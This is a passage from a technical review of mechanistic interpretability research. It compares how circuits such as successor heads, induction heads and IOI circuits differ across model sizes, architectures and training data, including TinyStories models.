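Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found successor heads, which promote "Tuesday" after "Monday", in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion weights. Their test needs no prompts. They pass a token such as "Monday" through the embedding and the first MLP block, apply one head's output weights as if the head attended only to that token, and convert the result into logits. The head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half the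 tokens in eight series, which include months, letters and the numbers up to 200.

Gould and colleagues worked out how the strongest of these heads operates in Pythia 1.4B. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the first MLP block and found ten features that track the last digit of a number. One of them is active for 2, 32 and 172, and also for "February", "second" and "twelve". They also trained a simple classifier to read the last digit of numbers, and it gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other seven series.

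They also edited these features. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head promote "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits to a lower digit mostly failed because the head favours larger values, a bias the ten features do not explain.

Gould and colleagues report similar features in other models and conclude that successor heads support the weak form of universality. The evidence spans more model families than the IOI results, but it concerns a single head rather than a whole circuit. It also doesn't show that the head does the same things in every model. In Pythia 1.4B, succession accounted for only 38% of the head's benefit on ordinary text. The head also helped complete acronyms, such as the letters after "Microsoft Test Manager (". A successor head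 in another model could pass the same test but do different things besides succession.

Heads of the same general kind can have a wider scope in a larger model. *Start Making Sense(s)* looked for heads that use context to resolve ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, the study measured the distance between the model's two representations of the ambiguous word. This distance explained 15% of the variation in human ratings of relatedness for Pythia 14M, 52% for Pythia 410M and 60% for Pythia 6.9B.

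Two heads in Pythia 14M attended strongly from "lamb" to the cue "marinated". When the researchers put "sort of" between the two words, one head still attended to the cue, but the other attended mainly to the word just before "lamb". When they changed the cue to a verb or a noun, mostly different heads responded. Pythia 410M had several heads that attended to the cue in all these versions. These heads seem to come closer to resolving ambiguity in general, although the study tested this only by looking at where they attend.

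Ablating the heads had an effect about 30 times larger in Pythia 14M than in Pythia 410M, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers ablated up to two of 24 heads in the small model and six of 384 in the large one. In the large model's best layer, the effect was no different from ablating control heads. Other heads there probably do overlapping work, so a head in a large model can have a more general function and still matter less to the result.

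Induction heads may broaden similarly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training passages that contributed most to these heads. In OLMo 2 1B and 7B, the top passages often contained repeated templates, tables of monthly values or fragments of code, and looked more abstract than those for Pythia 14M. This is consistent with Olsson and colleagues' finding of a head that matched words across translations. However, the comparison relies on a reading of selected examples, and the models differ in family and training text as well as size.

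### The number and depth of components

Circuits for the same task tend to contain more components in larger models. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of heads and MLP blocks in each circuit over all checkpoints and correlated that average with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With only six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to meet the usual significance level, so only the greater-than result is significant on its own.

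Larger models also have more components, from 54 in Pythia 70M to 1,056 in Pythia 2.8B. Across the six models, the number of components has a correlation of about 0.9 with model size. If a circuit always used the same share of a model's components, it would grow in much the same way even if larger models did the task no differently.

The relative depth of important heads also varies between models. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated individual heads in three Pythia models to find the one that mattered most for IOI in each. That head was about two thirds of the way up the 160-million-parameter model (layer 8 of 12), but only halfway up the 1.4-billion-parameter model (layer 12 of 24) and the 6.9-billion-parameter model (layer 16 of 32).

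### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh argues that the design of the attention layers determines how concentrated a circuit is, and that model size matters much less. In Pythia, every head has its own query, key and value. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value to save memory. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six query heads share each set.

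The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to ablate, starting with the most important, to cut a model's performance by 80%. The factual questions are those that every model in the family could answer.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
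| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gap between the families is much larger than any consistent effect of size. If grouped-query attention causes the gap, the many current large models that use it should be easier to study than researchers have assumed. But Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training text, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts differed as well, since Pythia had to continue a sentence while Qwen2.5 had to answer a question. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require otherwise matched models trained with and without it.

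The counts may not measure the same thing in both families. Removing a value disables six or seven query heads at once in Qwen2.5, where heads share values, but only one head in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head was in the first layer for both IOI and factual recall. A head used that early for every task may supply basic information about the text, in which case ablating it would damage the model generally rather than reveal a circuit. Venkatesh's control for IOI, a random head from a middle layer, can't rule this out. Ablating other first-layer heads and testing unrelated tasks would be more informative.

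The induction result for Pythia 160M also depends on the test. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in it, but Makou and colleagues measured at least 92.9% accuracy when a model of the same size had to continue a repeated list of words. Venkatesh's sequences repeated only a single token before the model had to answer, so it had less repeated text to use.

Other models with grouped-query attention spread a task over many heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studied three of them, with 3 to 4 billion weights, on a task that requires learning invented labels from examples in the prompt. In Qwen3 4B, removing any single head reduced the model's preference for the right label by at most 0.14 nats, but removing a group of twenty reduced it by 0.74. Information about which label to output was more concentrated in the shared values, where three of the 72 key–value groups in the relevant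 layers carried about half of it. Grouped-query attention may therefore concentrate some steps of a circuit without reducing the whole circuit to one head.

Venkatesh also reports a sudden change in factual recall as Qwen2.5 gets larger. Ablating all the attention heads in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the model with 0.5 billion weights, 97% in the model with 1.5 billion and 93% in the model with 7 billion. The most important head moved from the fifth layer to the first. Three sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. The paper also gives two different counts, one and eight, for the ablations needed in the smallest model. If the count of one is correct, the circuit was already concentrated in that model and only its location changed as the models got larger.

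Two results suggest that neither size nor attention design fully determines a circuit. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits for the same tasks in models with about 1 billion active weights each. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models from scratch and found that the diversity of the training data determined whether a mechanism for linking objects to their attributes emerged, while architecture made no difference. This second result is compatible with Venkatesh's hypothesis about concentration because it concerns whether a mechanism appears, not how many heads it uses.

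### Circuit analysis in Chinchilla

In 2023, most known circuits came from models no larger than GPT-2 small, and it wasn't clear that the methods used to find them would work on much larger models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested these methods on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, by finding the right answer and then outputting its letter. The table gives the accuracy of three Chinchilla models, scored either on the letter or on the probability of the answer's text.

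| Model | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not use it to choose the correct answer's letter. It also failed a simpler test that required no knowledge, only choosing the option that matched a given token.

The existing methods carried over well. Because the residual stream is a sum, Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each component directly added to the logit of the correct letter. Of more than 5,000 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When they patched in the activations of those 45 from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer.

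They also found part of the algorithm. One group of heads moves information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use it to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit. This resembles how S-inhibition heads direct the attention of the name mover heads in the IOI circuit.

Lieberum and colleagues were less successful in explaining what information the correct letter heads use. The heads' queries and keys could be compressed to three dimensions without loss, and these dimensions seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If the heads used only position, they should work equally well with other labels. With random capital letters instead of A to D, however, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly. The researchers concluded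 that the heads use both the position in the list and the particular letters.

They also described only the final part of the circuit in detail. Some components had a large direct effect but a much smaller effect when patched, perhaps because later components compensated. Later research has followed up on both gaps. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) proposes an explanation for how models adapt to unusual answer labels, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates choosing an answer from linking it to its symbol.

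Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the 7-billion-weight model failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in its training text, rather than because the mechanism needs a large model. Li and Subramani later studied multiple-choice circuits in models with only 2 to 4 billion weights, which supports this suspicion.

### A retrieval step that OLMo 2 1B never acquires

In a more recent case, OLMo 2 7B has a mechanism for handling invented labels that the 1B model lacks. The prompt contains lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. Nothing in training connects "bar" with bad reviews, so the model has to work out the connection from the examples.

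*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes how Qwen3 4B and two other models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers of Qwen3 copy the class of each example sentence, such as "complaint", into the residual stream at the label that follows it. About ninety heads in later layers, called readers, then match the class of the new sentence against these stored classes and retrieve the corresponding label. The readers work like induction heads, but match a category instead of an exact token. A third group of heads counteracts the model's tendency to favour the most recent label.

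To track this ability during training, the study used prompts in which every label appears only once, so copying a repeated label doesn't help. By 630 billion tokens of training, OLMo 2 7B favoured the right label with a margin of 0.86 nats, which makes that label about 2.4 times as likely as the wrong one. OLMo 2 1B still favoured the wrong label after 4 trillion tokens. The 1B model could already copy repeated labels at its first checkpoint, so it acquired an early part of the process but not the later one.

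The evidence that the 1B model lacks the readers is indirect, because the study inferred their absence from the model's answers. The study also used only 30 prompts per checkpoint and one training run per size. The 7B model's success was modest, with 67% accuracy when its margin turned positive.

Size alone cannot explain the gap, because Qwen3 0.6B, which is smaller than OLMo 2 1B, already has every part of the mechanism. The study removed heads one at a time from the upper part of four Qwen3 models and counted as readers those whose removal weakened the right answer. It also used meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and compared the normal prompts with versions in which the two labels were swapped. This separates the influence of the examples from that of the words' ordinary meanings:

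margin with normal labels = influence of examples + influence of meaning

margin with swapped labels = influence of examples − influence of meaning

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Share of tested heads | 24% | 17% | 14% | 16% |
| Influence of examples (nats) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Influence of meaning (nats) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
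| Margin with swapped labels (nats) | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

Earlier research found that only large models follow swapped labels. In Qwen3, this ability grows with model size without any new mechanism. The two influences cancel out at 0.6 billion parameters, while the influence of the examples is clearly stronger at 8 billion. A behaviour that seems to appear at a certain size may therefore come from a shift in the balance between mechanisms that smaller models already have.

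The larger Qwen3 models have more readers, but these make up a smaller share of the heads tested. The 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers, and their five strongest readers have the same layer and head numbers. Two random sets of five from the 640 heads tested would share 0.04 heads on average. Head numbers should be arbitrary in independent runs, so this match suggests that the two models had something in common at the start or during training. The study could not determine whether the cause was the starting weights, the order of the data or the task. The match does not hold across model families. The readers are in layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen3 4B but in layers 14 to 27 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, a model of similar size.

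### Using a small model's circuit to find a large model's

If small models can stand in for large ones, a circuit from the small model should help researchers find the corresponding one in the large model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They began with an importance score for every head and MLP block in the small model, then trained a matrix to convert these into scores for the large model's components:

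predicted scores for the large model = scores from the small model × learned matrix

During training, each component of the large model receives a mixture of its activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, with a larger share of the clean activation if the component's predicted score is high. Training adjusts the matrix until the large model's output is close to normal, with a penalty for keeping too many components. In the hardest test, Shao and colleagues trained the matrix on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

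They measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes and took the area under the resulting curve. An untrained random matrix scored 0.25. Circuits predicted for Llama 3 3B from the 1B model averaged 0.44 on the held-out tasks, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the 3B model. Shuffling the small model's scores lowered the result on every task, so the scores contained useful information. On IOI, though, the result fell only from 0.31 to 0.28, so even the most familiar circuit barely transferred by this measure.

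The results were worse for most other pairs of models. The table shows Shao and colleagues' best result for each pair on multiple-choice questions. The last column gives the predicted circuit's improvement over a random matrix as a share of the direct circuit's improvement.

| Small → large model | Random | Predicted | Direct | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
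| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report higher recovery rates for the last five pairs, between 28% and 50%, because they divide the predicted score by the direct one without subtracting the random baseline. The success from 1B to 3B is also partly due to a weak comparison, because the direct method did much worse in Llama 3 3B than in 8B, while the predicted circuits scored about the same in both.

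They also tried an untrained rule that matched layers by relative depth. It scored 0.25 on every task, no better than a random matrix. A component's relative depth in the small model is therefore not enough to find its counterpart in the large one.

The case for using small models is strongest for tasks they can already do. Pythia 70M, the smallest model that Tigges and colleagues and Makou and colleagues studied, never learned IOI, and its accuracy on the copying task was only 30–67%. Several of Makou and colleagues' measurements for it differed from those for the four larger models, which did the copying task almost perfectly. Tigges and colleagues found the same steps in every larger Pythia model they tested.

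But researchers chose these tasks partly because small models can do them. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, and most direct circuit searches still involve models of about 8 billion weights or fewer. For a harder task, the best small model to study may come from a different family. Qwen3 0.6B can retrieve invented labels, unlike OLMo 2 1B, so it is the better small model to study for that task even if the aim is to understand OLMo 2 7B. But Qwen3 0.6B and OLMo 2 7B differ in training text and architecture as well as size, so researchers would still have to confirm each step by ablation in the larger model.

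## Comparing models trained on simple text with models trained on broad text

Small and large models often differ in training text as well as size, and the text differs most when the small model was trained only on children's stories. Eldan and Li built the TinyStories dataset to find out whether small models wrote incoherent English because the language itself was too hard for them or because ordinary training text covered too much. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write stories of a few paragraphs using only words that a three-year-old would understand. Each prompt included a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words, because the stories were too similar without them. Many prompts also asked for a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending.

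Compared with a broad collection like the Pile, the stories lack most rare words and most facts about the world. They also lack long dependencies, since the average story has only 175 words. Their repetition is less varied too, consisting mostly of characters' names, a few objects and some stock phrases, while web text also has repetition in tables, code and markup. Models with fewer than 10 million weights still learned from the stories to write fluently, with almost perfect grammar.

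Finke and colleagues criticise TinyStories as formulaic. The phrase "once upon a time" appears in 59% of the stories, and "there was a little" in 28%. In their own dataset, SimpleStories, the most common four-word phrase is "took a deep breath", which appears in 7%. They got this variety by specifying each story's topic, theme and style, as well as the first letter and part of speech of its opening word. GPT-4o mini rated the two datasets about equally simple. Their models use a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, built around common prefixes and suffixes, instead of GPT-2's 50,257.

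To see whether the variety changed what models learn, Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each dataset. They calculated from the weights alone how strongly each token promotes every other token as its successor, then examined the strongest links. In both models, many of these joined two pieces of one word, such as "decor" and "ations". But the TinyStories model had more links between whole words, and its strongest link led from the start of a text to "once". Another 6–10% of its strongest links involved stray characters left by errors in the dataset. The weights reflected the text's stock phrases, but the comparison covers only two kinds of simple text, with one model trained on each.

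### Heads and neurons in story models

Eldan and Li examined a one-layer model with 16 attention heads as it wrote about Tom and Lucy searching for a banana in a park. Several heads attended to tokens a fixed distance back, and the distance differed between heads. Others attended according to meaning. In one head, "the" and "a" attended to "banana", in another they attended to "park", and in a third most words attended to the two names. Eldan and Li suggest that the fixed-distance heads help predict short grammatical words, while the others supply the things and people in the story. They did not test this by ablating heads. The word a head attends to is also not always the word the model writes next, since the "the" before "park" attended to "banana" in the first of these heads.

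Eldan and Li also examined individual neurons in an eight-layer model with 1 million weights. One neuron responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, one to actions and one to adjectives. A fourth, which they chose for its high activation, responded where a story introduces its main character. Two neurons from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, had no apparent role on the same stories. They call this preliminary evidence that small models trained on TinyStories are easier to interpret. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training text from the effect of size, since GPT-2 XL is 1,500 times larger and was trained on web pages.

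Later measurements suggest that training on simple text is not enough to make neurons easy to interpret. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories. In some of them, only a fixed number of neurons in each MLP block could be active at once. To score a model, they had GPT-4o mini describe 100 random neurons and then use each description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

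| Model trained on TinyStories | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | No limit | 57% |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 61% |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 67% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 87% |

All four models were trained on the same stories, so the limit on active neurons accounts for most of the gain in the last row. The ordinary models did only a little better than chance.

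### Circuits in story models

The sparse model also provides some of the most detailed circuits from a model trained on stories. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until the circuit reproduced the prediction with every other neuron set to zero. Eleven neurons recovered 95% of the probability, and when only those eleven were removed, the model kept about 20% of it.

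Neurons in the circuit's first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to a character's name or to signs of hunger. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs, especially "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. In 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons met the same standard, and the median size was 12.

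These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they leave out the attention heads that must carry the information about hunger to the end of the sentence. This makes them hard to compare with the induction and IOI circuits, which consist mainly of heads. Korznikov and colleagues report neurons for planning verbs, loud noises and the moral at the end of a story, and say the features cover only surface syntax, characters' states and simple story conventions. They attribute the absence of world knowledge and long-range dependencies to the model's small size, but the stories contain little of either, so a larger model trained on them might also lack such features.

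*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) reports a similar range of functions in a different part of a story model. The study split the weights of one attention block in an 8-million-weight TinyStories model into 100 small subnetworks. Most seemed to detect word pairs and phrases, points of grammar, or a subject mentioned earlier in the sentence. The decomposition had a reconstruction error of 40%, so these descriptions may leave out much of what the block does.

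### Few direct tests of induction and IOI

Few studies have tested story models for the two best-known circuits. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) ran ACDC, the search that removes connections one at a time, on the IOI task in a TinyStories model with 3 million weights. ACDC kept 79 connections. The paper is mainly about a training method that teaches a model to work with some of its own components switched off. One model trained this way had an IOI circuit of only 30 connections.

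We can't tell from the counts whether either model uses the GPT-2 small algorithm, because Ferrao and colleagues do not report what the heads in the circuits do. Finding a circuit of 79 connections also doesn't show that the model solves the task, because ACDC keeps connections that affect the output even when the output is wrong. The model may fail at IOI, since Pythia 70M, which is much larger, never learned it.

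Even a correct answer would not show which algorithm the model used. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task. A one-layer model with one head failed, but one with two heads solved the task perfectly. One head added up information about the names, and the other suppressed the wrong name. GPT-2 small's circuit has 26 heads and several stages, so very regular text may allow a much shorter solution. Stories are more varied than these symbols but less varied than web text, and a story model's solution could fall anywhere between the two.

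Eldan and Li's examples include one informal test that resembles IOI. In the prompt, Alice and Jack meet a girl who says she is Jane and asks their names. An eight-layer model with 28 million weights had Alice introduce herself and Jack. A one-layer model with 21 million weights had Jack introduce himself as Jane. The larger model avoided the most recent name in the prompt, as IOI requires. But the comparison uses one completion from each model, so it is only a reason to run the proper test.

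None of these studies trained the same architecture on both stories and broad text. They show what story models contain, but provide much less evidence about how those models' circuits differ from the ones that broad text would have produced.

### The case that story models learn only short patterns

One sceptical view is that studying story models reveals little about larger models, because story models mostly memorise which words follow which. On this view, a list of common two- and three-word sequences, with a few more complicated variants, would account for most of their output.

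*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how closely N-gram rules can match a model's predictions. An N-gram is a sequence of N tokens, and an N-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed a given sequence in the training text. Nguyen's rules use up to seven previous tokens and may keep, drop or generalise each of them. After "the small boat", one rule would count what followed that exact phrase, another what followed "the boat", and a third what followed "the", any word, then "boat". For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The chosen rule and the model had the same top token 79% of the time for TinyStories and 68% for Wikipedia.

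These figures support the sceptical view less than they first seem to. Nguyen picked the best of 378 rules after seeing the model's answer, so the result describes the model's predictions but doesn't explain how it makes them. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest recent sequence that also occurs in the training text, agreed with the TinyStories model only 57% of the time. The best rules limited to three tokens of context agreed 54% of the time, so much of the match depends on longer patterns. During training, the model's predictions first moved closer to those of the simple rules, then moved away from the rules that use four tokens or fewer while still getting closer to the longest rules.

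The gap between 79% and 68% suggests that short patterns explain more of a story model's behaviour than a Wikipedia model's, but the two models differed in more than their text. The TinyStories model had 160 million weights and was trained on its data four times, while the Wikipedia model had 1.4 billion and was trained on its data once. An N-gram match also doesn't rule out an induction circuit. If a story has already mentioned a "little girl", both a memorised phrase and an induction head would lead the model to predict "girl" the next time "little" appears.

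Defenders of story models reply that even a model that does only simple things can be useful, because researchers can understand all of it. In Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model, only 40 neurons are active at each token across all five layers, so a researcher can list every one that contributed. Researchers can also use the model to test other tools, because they know its true neurons. Korznikov and colleagues tried to recover these neurons with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs an MLP block's output, and with a transcoder, which learns to predict that output from the block's input. The transcoder's output vectors matched the true ones much better, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder (1 is a perfect match). Researchers could not run this test on a large model, because they don't know its true units.

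The sparse model has 40,960 neurons and 40 attention heads, and the published circuits explain 16 predictions, so a full account is still far off. There is already a good case for using story models to test methods. Using them to learn about circuits in other models is harder to justify without knowing whether simple and broad text produce the same circuits, which depends on what in a text makes a circuit form.

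### Repetition and reliability

For induction heads, the most important property of the training text is how often pairs of tokens repeat. Aoyama and colleagues describe it with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared earlier in the same passage. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. An invented passage of 14 tokens, counting full stops, shows how to measure both: "Mia had a red ball. Mia lost the red ball. She cried".

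| Repeated token | What followed it first | What followed it second | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | had | lost | No |
| red | ball | ball | Yes |
| ball | full stop | full stop | Yes |
| full stop | Mia | She | No |

Four of the 14 tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 29%. Two of the four are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 50%.

Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models, each on text with a different combination of frequency and reliability. They generated the text from the statistics of real word pairs and imposed the chosen values on the second half of each 64-token sequence. In some combinations a strong induction head formed, while in others none did. A fitted curve gives the boundary between them:

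reliability at the boundary = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 16% |

Reliability matters more than frequency for whether induction heads form. They formed in models trained on text with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not when the two values were swapped, even though 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because an induction head copies what came next last time, which is wrong nine times out of ten when reliability is 10%.

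The curve marks where the best head's predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5, so weaker induction heads can form below it. At a frequency of 10%, for example, heads formed when the reliability was 30%, although the curve is at 37% there. Other properties of the text also mattered below the curve. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial languages that varied in three ways: whether each word affects the next, whether words fall into categories, and how unevenly common the words are. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, induction heads formed only in the language most like a natural one, which had dependence between neighbouring words, categories and a few very common words. When both values were 90%, categories and word frequencies made no difference, but no head met the prefix-matching criterion if each word was independent of the one before it.

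Very short contexts also prevent induction heads from forming. None formed when Aoyama and colleagues trained models on web text in sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. They suspect that such sequences contain too few repeated pairs. A separate experiment with fixed batch size and context length supports this explanation, since no induction heads formed when only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair. Story models usually have contexts of at least 256 tokens, so context length shouldn't be an obstacle for them.

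### Tracing a head to its training text

Artificial text can show which properties are sufficient for a circuit, but not which passages in a real collection build it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimates this for each passage with a formula called an influence function:

influence of a passage on a head = −(gradient of the passage's loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the head's score)

Both gradients are with respect to the head's weights only. H⁻¹ is the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss as those weights change. A positive influence means more training on the passage should raise the head's score.

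The study applied the formula to induction heads and previous-token heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, then checked the estimates by retraining. In one set of runs, it removed the effect of the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, during the period when the heads normally form, which delayed or weakened the heads. In another set, it inserted extra copies of the same passages, and the heads formed sooner. Removing or copying an equal number of random passages had little effect. Because these experiments manipulated the training text itself, they are stronger evidence about causes than any correlation between a text and a circuit.

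The most influential passages for induction heads were highly repetitive. They included XML files, LaTeX (a markup language for scientific papers), computer code and strings of meaningless characters, all of which story collections leave out. However, models trained with and without the influential passages ended up with similar head scores. Heads also continued to develop when training ignored a random 95% of the passages in the critical period. Influential passages were spread evenly through the training text, and those from other periods worked just as well when moved into the critical period. Repetitive text therefore seems to speed up a process that most ordinary text also supports.

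This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues' result that more repetition in web text made the score rise faster. The Pile probably contains so much reliable repetition that removing a tenth of the passages still leaves it above the boundary. Simple text could differ more because it might lack several kinds of repetition at once.

Variety matters as well as quantity. In the same study, a language model found patterns in the 2,000 most influential passages and wrote programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised induction scores by 10–16% in all four models. In Pythia 14M, synthetic passages worked better than the same number of real ones up to 50,000 passages, but real passages worked better at 100,000. One explanation suggested in the study is that the limited set of synthetic patterns had become redundant. If so, a story collection that repeats a few formulas may also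 provide less training in induction than its amount of repetition would suggest.

Influence scores count only a passage's effect on a head's own weights, so they miss passages that help an induction head by improving the previous-token head it depends on.

In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a longer training run. They used influence scores to select the first 1.2 billion training tokens for a model with 1.485 billion weights. The first passages exercised both steps of the induction circuit, and later ones concentrated on matching the current token to its earlier occurrence. Training then continued on ordinary text up to 100 billion tokens. A comparison model was trained on the same text overall, in the usual order.

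The model with the selected opening reached the other model's final performance after 82 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the end, long after the special ordering had stopped. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues found that selecting passages by their influence on heads that were still forming worked better than selecting them by their influence on finished heads. When they changed only the order of the selected text in a 160-million-weight model, predictions improved for mathematics and code but not for web pages. Better predictions also don't prove that the induction circuit was responsible, because text chosen for its effect on one circuit can teach other things too.

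### A prediction for stories

These results imply that induction heads should form in story models with at least two layers. A story has few distinct words and keeps returning to the same characters, so the frequency of repeats is probably well above 10%. If it is 30%, only one repeat in four has to continue as it did before to reach the boundary.

The first step is to count both quantities in the corpus, which requires no training. The count has to use the model's own tokenizer, because splitting words into pieces creates extra repeated pairs. It also has to pack stories into sequences the way the developers did. A 512-token sequence can hold two average TinyStories. If 59% of stories contain "once upon a time", both stories in a random pair contain it about 35% of the time. In those sequences, the phrase counts as a repeated pair unless the developers blocked attention between stories,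 as Nguyen did.

The frequency and reliability of repeats don't show whether a model needs induction to predict them. A model trained on stories can memorise "once upon a time" and then predict "upon" from its weights, without looking back to an earlier occurrence. Such repeats add to both quantities but may do little to help an induction head develop. In the research on artificial sequences, relying on a simpler method similarly seemed to delay the switch to induction.

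A researcher could test this with two edited versions of SimpleStories in which every character's name is two tokens long. In the first version, the same few names appear in every story, so the model can memorise which second token follows each first token. In the second, each story uses new random pairs, so the model can complete a name only by looking back to its earlier mention. Both versions have nearly the same frequency and reliability. If only these two quantities determine how fast induction heads develop, the heads should develop equally fast in both versions. If memorised pairs contribute less to their development, the heads' scores should rise faster in the second version.

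The main measurement would be the best head's prefix-matching score in four seeds of each version. For batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, the timing law's estimate is 84 million tokens, so checkpoints would be closely spaced between 10 and 200 million. Because the score is measured on random tokens, which don't resemble stories, it might miss a head that copies only names. Researchers should therefore also ablate the highest-scoring heads and measure how much worse the model becomes at completing names in new stories. A third group, trained on a matched sample of web text with the same tokenizer and settings, would provide the direct comparison between simple and broad text that existing studies lack.

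## Testing whether a circuit keeps the same parts

Researchers usually compare models using one checkpoint from each. If a circuit keeps changing after it forms, the result depends on which checkpoint they choose. Researchers can't detect turnover, the replacement of a circuit's components while the behaviour continues, from a model's answers.

To detect turnover, researchers have to find the circuit afresh at every checkpoint. Finding it once in the finished model and tracing its heads backward is quicker, but misses every head that dropped out of the circuit during training. Xu screened every head of three models at up to ten checkpoints each. In Pythia 1B, five heads were above the threshold for induction at 6 billion tokens, after 2% of training. Three of them later fell below it, and the other two are among the three heads above the threshold in the finished model. Tracing back from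 the finished model would therefore make the circuit look two thirds complete at 6 billion tokens and miss the three heads that dropped out.

Fresh searches also pick up noise. Méloux and colleagues found that redrawing the prompts is enough to change the circuit. They point out that most search methods average importance scores over a set of prompts and then apply a cut-off, so a small fluctuation in a score can add or remove a whole component. Running the search twice at the same checkpoint with different prompts gives a measure of this noise. If those two circuits have an overlap of 0.6, and circuits from two different checkpoints have an overlap of 0.55, there is little sign of turnover. An overlap of 0.3 between the checkpoints would be much better evidence of turnover.

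### Name movers and successor heads in Pythia

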